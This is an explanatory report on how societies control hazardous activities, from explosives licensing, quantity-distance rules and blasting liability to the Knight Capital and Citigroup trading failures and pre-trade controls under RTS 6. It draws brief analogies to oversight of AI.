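Of the hazards explosives create, only fire gives people some warning. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) notes that heat usually takes longer to injure people than blast or flying fragments, so they have a better chance of surviving it. But a fire among explosives can turn into a detonation, and people at the scene may not know how long they have before it does.

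### Licences, stores and records

Parliament passed the *Explosives Act 1875* after two disasters. An explosion at a guncotton works in Stowmarket killed more than 20 people in 1871, and three years later a barge carrying gunpowder blew up on the Regent's Canal in London. Vivian Majendie, the army officer who investigated both, helped draft the Act and led the inspectorate that enforced it.

The *Explosives Act 1875* set a penalty of up to £100 a day for making gunpowder outside a lawful factory. People could keep gunpowder only in factories, licensed magazines and stores, or registered premises, unless it was for private use. A factory's licence set the maximum amount for each building, taking account of its distance from the other buildings. It also limited how many people could work in each building, which reduced the number an explosion could kill but did nothing to prevent one.

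The *Explosives Act 1875* let government inspectors enter any factory or store by day or night, and barred anyone with an interest in the explosives trade from being an inspector. Britain has since replaced most of the Act, and the Explosives Regulations 2014 now cover much of what it covered. According to the Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03 OME PART 2 JSP 482* (2019), licence holders must try to prevent fires and explosions, and must also limit their spread and protect people from their effects.

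In the United States, manufacturers, importers and dealers also need a federal licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and most users need a permit. Until 2003, people could buy explosives within their own state without a federal permit. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 ended that, and extended background checks from the people who run the business to employees who handle explosives. Federal law bars fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people with serious criminal convictions and some others from possessing explosives, but background checks can only identify people who already have a record.

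Licence holders must keep explosives in approved stores called magazines, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets construction standards for five types. Detonators, the small devices that set off a larger charge, generally need a separate magazine, and ATF's *Quantity and storage restrictions* allows only a few related items alongside them. This separation makes an accident with a detonator less likely to set off the main stock, and a thief who breaks into one magazine does not get both detonators and the explosives they set off. No magazine may hold more than 300,000 pounds of explosives or 20 million detonators unless ATF's director approves it.

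Records and markings let investigators trace explosives that go missing. US manufacturers must mark their products with the company's name and the place, date and shift of manufacture, and sellers record who buys them. EU law requires a unique code on each item of civil explosive, and businesses keep records for ten years. A code on a wrapper helps when police recover explosives intact, but it is unlikely to survive an explosion. Switzerland therefore requires manufacturers to add tiny coded particles that investigators can find in the debris. The US National Research Council advised against a similar requirement in 1998, partly because it doubted that the benefits would justify the cost.

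Anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock has 24 hours to tell the authorities, according to ATF's *Reporting theft or loss of explosive materials*. A licence holder who fails to report a theft can go to prison for up to five years, and anyone else for up to one, according to ATF's *Failure to report theft or loss*. However, the 24 hours start only when someone notices. Owners must inspect their magazines at least every seven days, so ATF might not hear about a theft until eight days after it happened, even if everyone obeyed the rules.

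All these controls cover finished explosives. A person who cannot get a licence may try to make explosives from chemicals with ordinary uses, so some governments also regulate these chemicals, known as precursors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) replaced a 2013 regulation. It bars the public from buying certain precursors above set concentrations, although member states may license some exceptions. Businesses can still buy them, but the seller must check the customer's trade and intended use.

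The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) describes a duty to report suspicious transactions throughout the supply chain. Sellers and online marketplaces must report them within 24 hours. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) records that the rules applied from February 2021 and that the regulation gave the European Commission until February 2026 to evaluate it.

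Precursor chemicals are harder to control than finished explosives because many people have a good reason to buy them. In 2007, the US Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but had not issued a final one by more than a decade later.

### The quantity-distance rule

A quantity-distance rule sets how far explosives must be kept from people according to the amount stored. The basic formula is:

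D = K × W^(1/3)

Here D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosives in pounds, and K is a number that depends on how much risk the regulator will accept. The formula uses the cube root of the weight because a blast spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance. So eight times as much explosive produces the same peak pressure at twice the distance.

For inhabited buildings, the Department of Defense sets K at 40 when a site holds less than 100,000 pounds. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so 1,000 pounds must be 400 feet from the nearest home. The cube root of 8,000 is 20, so 8,000 pounds must be 800 feet away.

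ATF's *Table of distances for storage of explosive materials*, which governs civilian stores, gives the same two distances for magazines behind a barricade, such as an earth bank. Without a barricade, both distances double. The table also sets shorter distances for roads, railways and neighbouring magazines:

| Amount stored, with a barricade | Inhabited building | Passenger railway or busy road | Quieter road | Next magazine |
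|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lb | 400 ft | 300 ft | 160 ft | 36 ft |
| 8,000 lb | 800 ft | 600 ft | 250 ft | 72 ft |
| 300,000 lb | 2,275 ft | 2,000 ft | 690 ft | 385 ft |

A busy road is one that carries more than 3,000 vehicles a day. The distance is shorter for roads than for houses because people on a road are less likely to be within range when the magazine explodes. People in a passing car spend only a few seconds there, whereas a family may be at home all night.

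ATF describes the tables as protection for the public "in the event of a magazine explosion". That protection is incomplete even at the full distance. At K = 40, the Department of Defense expects a peak pressure of 1.2 pounds per square inch above normal, enough to break at least 85 per cent of typical windows that face the blast. The department also warns that ordinary buildings may not protect people completely. At less than half the distance, where K is 18, repairs could cost at least half a building's value.

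The Department of Defense calculates a separate distance for fragments, at which dangerous ones thin out to one for every 600 square feet. If a standing person presents a target of about six square feet, the regulation allows roughly a one in 100 chance of being hit at that distance.

K is a policy choice, and the civilian and military rules differ. Above 10,000 pounds, the distances in ATF's table for barricaded magazines fall below K = 40. At 300,000 pounds, the table requires 2,275 feet, or K = 34. The Department of Defense uses K = 50 for quantities that large, which gives about 3,350 feet. But the Department does not require extra distance from homes when there is no barricade, so ATF is stricter about small magazines without barricades.

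Who wrote the civilian table may be part of the explanation. The table dates from 1910, and the Institute of Makers of Explosives, a trade association, approved the current version in 1991. Manufacturers know a great deal about explosions, but they also have to pay for the land kept empty.

The formula gives owners a reason to divide their stock. Someone with 8,000 pounds in one barricaded magazine needs 800 feet of clear land around it. If the owner splits the stock among eight magazines of 1,000 pounds, each needs only 400 feet. The magazines must be at least 36 feet apart, so that an explosion in one is unlikely to set off the next. The law treats magazines closer than that as one, with their contents added together.

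This regime does not depend on anyone predicting when or why a magazine will explode. An inspector needs to know only what the magazine holds, how much of it there is and how far away the neighbours are. But the distance protects people only while the land in between stays empty.

### Who pays for careful blasting

A contractor who blasts rock near other people's buildings may damage them even when working carefully. Most American courts apply strict liability, so the contractor has to pay for the damage anyway.

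New York's courts took more than a century to settle whether people harmed by blasting had to prove negligence. In *Hay v. Cohoes Company* (1849), a company digging a canal blasted debris onto a neighbour's house, and the court made it pay without proof of negligence. But in *Booth v. Rome, Watertown & Ogdensburg Terminal Railroad* (1893), the court required that proof because the blasting had damaged a house by shaking it, without throwing anything onto the land.

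A federal appeals court rejected that distinction in *Exner v. Sherman Power Construction Company* (1931), a case about stored dynamite that exploded and injured a woman in her home. New York abandoned it in *Spano v. Perini Corporation* (1969). Contractors tunnelling in Brooklyn had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage, wrecking it. The owner did not try to prove that the contractors were careless. The court accepted that blasting was lawful and often necessary, but held that the people doing it should pay for the damage, rather than a neighbour who had no part in the work.

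Care is no defence because the rule exists for the danger that remains after someone has taken care. An explosion may also destroy the evidence of what caused it, as the Washington Supreme Court observed in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a case about a petrol trailer. If victims had to prove negligence, they might find it hardest to win compensation for the most destructive accidents.

Strict liability has limits. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Company* (1954), blasting more than two miles away frightened mother mink on a fur farm, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting exceptionally dangerous. Strict liability is narrower still in English law. In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector. The House of Lords rejected the inspector's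 strict liability claim because nothing dangerous had escaped from the site.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) explained that both kinds of liability give people a reason to be careful, but only strict liability gives them a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Suppose a contractor can clear some rock by blasting for $50,000 or by digging for $60,000, and even careful blasting causes an average of $15,000 in damage next door. Under a negligence rule, a careful contractor pays nothing for the damage and chooses to blast. Strict liability raises the contractor's cost of blasting to $65,000, which makes digging cheaper. Some writers now propose strict liability for AI.

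This incentive works only if the contractor can pay for the damage. A firm with $1 million in assets and insurance loses the same amount in a $2 million accident as in a $200 million one. The rule is therefore weakest where a small firm keeps enough material to destroy a neighbourhood.

### West and Beirut

Fire broke out at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, on 17 April 2013. About twenty minutes later, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated. The explosion killed 15 people, including 12 who had come to fight the fire or help, and injured more than 260. The US Chemical Safety Board (2016), which investigates industrial accidents, found that the depot had kept the fertiliser in wooden bins in a building without sprinklers. ATF concluded in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately, but did not name a suspect.

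Federal explosives law did not treat the fertiliser as an explosive, so the most important rule, which sets a minimum distance based on the quantity stored, did not apply. The depot opened in the early 1960s, and the town grew towards it. By 2013, flats stood about 450 feet away and a school about 550 feet away. If ATF's table had counted the fertiliser pound for pound as high explosive, 30 tons would have required 1,515 feet with a barricade and 2,000 without. This overstates the hazard, because a pound of fertiliser produces a weaker blast than a pound of high explosive, but even a third of the weight would have required 975 feet.

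Other rules existed but did little. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a standard for storing ammonium nitrate, but had last inspected the depot in 1985. The company should have reported its stock to the Department of Homeland Security under a chemical-security programme. Reuters calculated that the company held 1,350 times the amount that required a report. It had told the state of Texas about the same stock, so it may have been unaware of the federal requirement rather than hiding anything. Federal officials could have found the depot by comparing the state's list with their own.

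The company had $1 million of liability insurance, and the Chemical Safety Board put insured losses at around $230 million. The owners could not have paid for the damage under any liability rule, and they were not required to buy enough insurance to cover it.

Officials in Beirut knew about the danger for years. A ship carrying 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate stopped there in 2013, and port authorities detained it over safety problems and unpaid fees. They moved the cargo to a warehouse the following year. Customs officials repeatedly wrote to a judge asking for permission to export or sell it. Human Rights Watch (2021), in *They Killed Us from the Inside*, found that port, customs, security and government officials had known about the cargo and failed to act.

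On 4 August 2020 a fire reached ammonium nitrate stored in a warehouse at the port of Beirut. The explosion killed more than 200 people, injured thousands and left about 300,000 homeless. The dead included ten members of a fire crew whom dispatchers had sent without telling them what was in the warehouse. One early account blamed welders who had been repairing the building to keep thieves out, but that remains unproven.

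The warehouse contained about 20 times the 300,000 pounds that ATF normally allows in one magazine. If all of it had been high explosive, the American military formula would have required about 2.8 kilometres between the warehouse and the nearest home, but crowded neighbourhoods stood well within one kilometre.

Lebanon already had rules on importing and storing dangerous materials, so the main failure was enforcement. The cargo's owners were hard to identify, which made it easier for everyone to treat the problem as someone else's. Record-keeping may also have failed. The FBI estimated that only about 552 tonnes exploded, according to Reuters, and nobody has fully accounted for the rest. Some may have burned or scattered, but thieves may have taken some before the fire.

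At both sites, people had time to respond to the fire before the detonation, but some moved closer without reliable information about what was burning.

### The chemical-security programme that lapsed

The programme that West's fertiliser depot had failed to report to was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS. The Department of Homeland Security established it in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the places that held them. Sites had to report any listed chemical above a threshold quantity, and officials then decided which of them were high-risk. (Compute thresholds for AI, which apply legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, have a similar role.)

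By 2023, the programme classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. These sites had to write security plans that met 18 standards, which covered areas such as fences, cybersecurity and staff checks. The department planned to inspect them every two years. It told sites what their security had to achieve but let them choose how. This made the rules easier to adapt to very different sites, but it also made the programme depend on inspectors who understood each one.

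Congress let the programme expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate just before the summer recess. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records his complaint that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other federal rules. He had some evidence of duplication, since GAO had found in 2021 that six of the eight other programmes it compared with CFATS had overlapping requirements. But GAO had also found that some facilities Congress had exempted from CFATS might not have adequate rules.

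Paul also argued that every company has its own incentive to protect hazardous chemicals, as Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reported. That is true up to a point, but a company's incentive depends on what it stands to lose, and the owners in West stood to lose far less than their neighbours. The industry itself wanted the programme back, partly because companies cannot check their workers against the terrorist watchlist, which only the government can access.

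Axios expected Congress to renew the programme that September. Congress did not, and CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that the programme is still lapsed. Facilities no longer have to report their chemicals, follow their security plans or admit the programme's inspectors. This gap exists because Congress wrote the rules with an expiry date and did not renew them, not because the rules were evaded or left unenforced.

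The government can also do much less than before to help sites that want to protect themselves. GAO found that the responsible agency's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. The agency still offers training and guidance, but it has stopped most on-site assessments. Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

GAO recommended a voluntary scheme for checking workers against the watchlist. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, and GAO acknowledged that a scheme without a regulatory framework could raise complex legal and practical problems. Under CFATS, the government had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. This cost the agency about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, but the figure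 excludes anyone the checks deterred from applying.

It is hard to say how much security the country has lost. The agency has not assessed the effect of ending the programme, and GAO could not estimate it from old inspection data because the agency no longer keeps the data in a usable form. Even a long period without an attack would not show whether security had declined, because such attacks were rare while the programme was running.

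## How are trading firms kept in control of their own programs?

Regulators require trading firms to put automatic limits between their programs and the market, and to be able to switch the programs off. These controls are used in place of a safe distance like the one around an explosives store, which has no equivalent for trading programs.

High-frequency trading firms mostly trade with their own money. Many are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same share at the same time. A firm might offer to buy at $20.00 and sell at $20.01, and earn a cent whenever it does both. If bad news cuts the share's value to $19.95, other traders will rush to sell to the firm at $20.00, so it has to cancel its offer first. Other firms look for a share that costs less on one exchange than on another, then buy on the first and sell on the second until the gap closes.

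The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) calls such firms a major source of liquidity, meaning they help others buy or sell quickly. Each trade earns very little, so they depend on making a great many, and a faulty program can repeat a mistake just as many times.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it accidentally bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

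The fault lay in a router, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched the function back on, it would now keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

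In late July 2012 Knight updated the router so that its customers could join a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. An order carrying the flag would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

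Knight had a warning on 1 August before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails with the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

The eighth server received 212 customer orders and sent child orders for them without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded the orders as complete, but the router did not receive that information. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

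People were watching for much of this time. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system could not match to an order. But this account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these had come from. Their monitoring screen did not show each account's limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and Power Peg started running on those too.

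The router made each trade too quickly for Knight's staff to stop it, but they had 45 minutes in which to disconnect the router. Disconnecting it would have taken only a moment once someone had decided to do it. The staff spent the time trying to understand what was happening, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a system they did not understand.

Knight lost more than $460 million. Its trades helped some other investors and hurt others. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in each. Investors rescued the company with $400 million within days, and it merged with a rival the following year. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of Knight's loss, in its first enforcement action under the rule that Knight had broken.

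### Rules for firms that trade by program

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, which was already in force when Knight failed. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. Before the rule, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's name without first checking the orders.

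The rule requires pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that block an order breaching a set limit before it reaches the market. One kind limits the total amount at risk. If a customer has a $10 million limit and $9.8 million already committed, the broker's system must reject a new $300,000 order. A second kind blocks likely mistakes, such as an order at an absurd price, an unusually large order, or the same order sent repeatedly. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

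The rule lets each broker set its own limits. A broker knows its own business better than the SEC does, and a sensible limit for a large bank might bankrupt a small firm. But a broker can also set a limit so high that it never takes effect. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over limits of this kind. For one stock, Merrill had allowed orders of up to five million shares when only about 79,000 were traded on a typical day.

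The European Union's rules go into more detail. Article 17 of MiFID II, the directive that has governed EU securities markets since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls* lists the aims of these systems and controls, which include enforcing trading limits, preventing mistaken orders and ensuring the systems can't be used for market abuse. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which lawyers call RTS 6, sets out how firms must meet this requirement. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

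Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm before using it, in an environment separate from the one where it trades. Someone designated by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must also set limits beforehand on how many securities the algorithm can trade, how many orders it can send and how large a position it can build. Whenever the firm changes the software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

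While a program is trading, pre-trade controls must block orders that are too large or outside a set price range, and must stop the program from sending too many messages. An execution throttle counts how often a strategy has run and disables it after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The person in charge of the algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must someone in a separate risk function who does not report to that person. Their screens must show alerts within five seconds of a problem.

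RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which it defines as the ability to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can use the kill switch selectively.

Once a year, the firm must assess whether it complies with the rules and test whether its systems can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. Its risk staff write a report, and senior managers approve it. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and must always be able to contact someone with access to the kill switch.

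Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 introduced the labelling rule that Chesterman favoured, and MiFID II later extended labelling across the EU. The label lets an exchange group orders by algorithm, so investigators can see that 10,000 apparently separate orders all came from one program, but not how that program works.

The United States built a much larger record of orders, called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Officials had taken almost five months to publish their account of the Flash Crash of May 2010, partly because the data came from many exchanges in different formats. The SEC adopted the rule creating a single audit trail in July 2012, three weeks before Knight's failure, but firms did not start reporting until 2020. The audit trail records each order in US shares and options from when a customer or firm creates it, through every change and transfer, until it is executed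 or cancelled. Firms must report each day's events by 8 a.m. the next trading day.

Critics object to the audit trail's cost and to how much information it gives the government about private investors. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring firms to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. That July, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers.

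### Which checks would have stopped Knight's orders?

Testing the new code would probably not have helped, because the new code worked. The fault existed only on a live server that had not received the new code, and RTS 6 requires firms to test away from their live servers. A test of Power Peg in 2005 would have revealed the missing counter, but firms rarely test functions they have stopped using, and deleting Power Peg would have been simpler.

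A second person checking the release could have prevented the failure, and the SEC thought a simple double-check would have been enough. RTS 6 requires someone to review a significant change before the firm makes it. But that review might have covered only the plan, with no one checking afterwards that all eight servers were running the same code.

A limit on the size of each order would not have caught the problem, which was the abnormal number of orders. Knight traded about 397 million shares in four million trades, an average of roughly 100 shares each, which is an ordinary size.

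Price limits would have caught some of them late. Knight had a limit that blocked orders more than 9.5 per cent away from the best price available when the parent order arrived. It did not cover the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened, for the opening auction. Even if it had covered them, it would not have blocked trading in most of the affected stocks, because their prices did not move that far.

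A check for repetition would have worked much better. The 212 parent orders produced an average of about 19,000 trades each, so an execution throttle set at even a thousand repetitions per order would have disabled the strategy early on. A firm-wide cap on messages might not have been triggered, since Knight sent huge numbers of orders on a normal day. Comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had asked for would have been more precise still, and the SEC criticised Knight for not making this comparison. Knight did check orders for errors, but it did so before they reached the router, which generated the extra orders.

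A limit on the amount at risk would also have worked. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and even at a tenth of that rate they would have passed the limit in about eight seconds.

The Market Access Rule required a limit for the whole firm, which would have been much higher. If Knight had set it at $200 million, the router would have reached it in about 80 seconds at the average rate. If losses had been in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $14 million, which would have hurt but which a company of its size could have survived.

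Faster alerts would have helped little, because Knight's staff already knew that something was wrong. A kill switch could have ended the episode at any time, but only if somebody had used it and it had cut off the router. Strictly, a kill switch under RTS 6 only cancels unexecuted orders. That would not have undone the completed trades or stopped Power Peg from sending new orders, but RTS 6 separately requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down.

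Order labels might have shortened the search for the cause if they had distinguished Power Peg from the new code. But they might also have misled people, because the orders carried a flag that Knight now used for the new programme. The Consolidated Audit Trail would have received its reports the next morning, too late to stop any orders, though it could have helped the SEC afterwards.

Knight had already done the kind of self-assessment that both sets of rules require and concluded that it complied with the Market Access Rule. Its reviewers listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting error that he did not notice.

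The controls most likely to have stopped the orders were automatic and sat between the router and the exchange. They only had to count orders, shares or dollars, not recognise the fault. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs, has proposed similar controls for AI agents. Such controls worked for trading partly because every action is an order with a price and a quantity, as meelod pointed out.

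### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in its London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for number of units instead of the box for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

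The trader then checked the value and saw the expected number. A data feed was down that morning, so the software had replaced the missing price with minus one, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed a value of minus 58,000,000. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss with a click. The basket then went to an algorithm that splits orders into small pieces and sells them over the day to avoid moving the price too much.

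| Check | What happened | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders | $248 billion |
| Soft blocks, listed in a pop-up box | Fired, but the trader overrode them all | None |
| Hard block on the value of the whole basket | Did not exist in London | None |
| Final confirmation box | Displayed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" | None |
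| Checks on entry to the trading system | Rejected seven orders | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $163 billion |
| Staff monitoring | Nobody warned the trader | None |

The pop-up contained 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without scrolling down. One soft block applied to the whole basket, but because of the missing data, its warning showed only that the value could not be found. Under RTS 6, a firm may override a block only in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. At Citigroup, the trader could override soft blocks with a click, without anyone else's approval.

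A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped every order in it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had added it to the London system. The checks on entry rejected seven orders, but only because data was missing or some markets were closed for the holiday.

The automatic suspensions did much more, although one of them was badly set and suspended only eight orders. It paused trading in a stock once the price had moved by a given percentage. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

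The monitoring failed almost completely. The team responsible was on leave and had handed over to colleagues who normally watched clients' orders. Those colleagues received 284 alerts about large orders and did not act on them. They noticed European markets falling, and rang other desks and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British banks and investment firms. The second team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trading had ended.

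The trader found the mistake by looking at a different screen, and cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was only 0.3 per cent of the mistaken order but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of European shares had fallen 4 per cent within the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

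The controls therefore kept the loss from a potentially enormous error to roughly a tenth of Knight's. The selling algorithm also helped, because it worked slowly. If the trader had sold everything at once, the suspensions might have come too late to stop many of the orders.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after discounts for settling early. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose barristers advised the PRA, called the case the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. A week later Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German company €12.975 million for lacking effective trading limits and controls against mistaken orders.

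The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, Citigroup had tried to buy and sell the same block of shares at the same price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split up the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not notice that the sale had failed too. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price and cost Citigroup $2.7 million. Citigroup later improved the checks on order size.

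Knight had also had a smaller accident first, in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems might send mistaken orders for different reasons. Staff at both companies treated an early failure as a fault in one program, when it was also evidence about the firm's controls overall.

Citigroup corrected the main gaps within two weeks of the 2022 error, and no technical obstacle had prevented it from doing so earlier. It added the missing hard block, cut the limit for a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent.

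### What inspectors have found since

The FCA's 2025 review covered ten firms of various sizes that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Knight had no adequate check at the point where orders left the firm.

The supporting work was less consistent. Some firms had tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, or had no written testing procedures. Some that used algorithms from outside suppliers had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. Compliance staff at certain firms knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders, and sometimes a few people had to handle a large number of alerts about possible market abuse. Self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review, but some skipped parts of RTS 6.

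The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It also used attestations with two of the firms, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom of information request. An attestation is a formal statement that a firm has done what the regulator asked.

The results for the most important controls are encouraging, but the FCA relied mainly on firms' own documents, a data request and meetings. Knight had also appeared compliant in its own documents. An inspector would learn more by sending deliberately faulty orders through a copy of the firm's whole system and seeing where they stopped. The PRA criticised Citigroup for never running roughly this kind of test. Citigroup had tested each system separately, but the 2022 error passed through several.

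EU regulators examined pre-trade controls together in 2024. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes this as a response to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which accompanied Citigroup's error. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drew on what they learned in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). When it announced the briefing, ESMA (2026) acknowledged that national regulators had supervised pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing differently. These differences had therefore persisted for about eight years under the same regulation.

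ESMA's supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading gives guidance on hard and soft blocks, and on who inside a firm should be responsible for them. It also covers firms that use AI in their algorithms. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, these firms should be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The briefing is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement from the supervisor.

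Nobody publishes a count of the mistaken orders that pre-trade controls block each year, so the public record consists mostly of failures. It can show that a limit was missing or too high, but not how often the limits work. Limits on individual firms also don't prevent a crash in which every firm stays within its own limits, so exchanges can also halt trading for everyone.

### The dispute over source code

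American futures markets, where people trade contracts on things like oil, wheat and share indices, have their own regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required many automated trading firms to register, test their programs and use pre-trade controls. Much of this resembled what the SEC and the EU were already doing. Firms objected mainly to the proposal's cost and breadth.

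The proposal's rules on source code caused far more anger. Firms would have had to keep a full history of the code behind their trading programs and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it on request, without a subpoena, like an ordinary business record. The CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, a legal demand that a firm can contest in court before handing anything over.

A trading firm's code may be the most valuable thing it owns. A rival who obtained it could copy the strategy, or predict the program's trades and trade against them. Firms also doubted that the government could keep code safe. Only a few months earlier, the government had revealed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected that firms would lose the chance to challenge a demand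 for their code before handing it over.

In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a special request approved by a vote of the commissioners. Giancarlo still opposed it, because the special request would bypass the courts. He became acting chairman two months later, and the proposal went no further. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew it and adopted three broad principles. These require futures exchanges to have rules and controls against disruption from electronic trading, and to report serious disruptions to the CFTC. The duty falls on the exchanges rather than directly on the firms whose programs trade there.

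The firms had the better argument about routine code inspection, at least as a way of preventing accidents. An official who read Knight's new code in July 2012 would have found that it worked. The danger came from old code on one server, and finding it would have required checking what each machine was running. Citigroup's error began with someone entering a number in the wrong box. Code is more useful to investigators after a failure, when they know which behaviour they need to explain, and by then they can usually justify a subpoena.

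When the CFTC's proposal was defeated, the agency also lost the parts that had little to do with code, such as direct duties on firms to test their programs. A regulator can get useful information without asking for the code itself. Article 17 of MiFID II, for example, lets national authorities demand a description of a firm's strategies, the limits it has set, its main controls and the results of its tests.

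## Does halting or slowing a whole market work?

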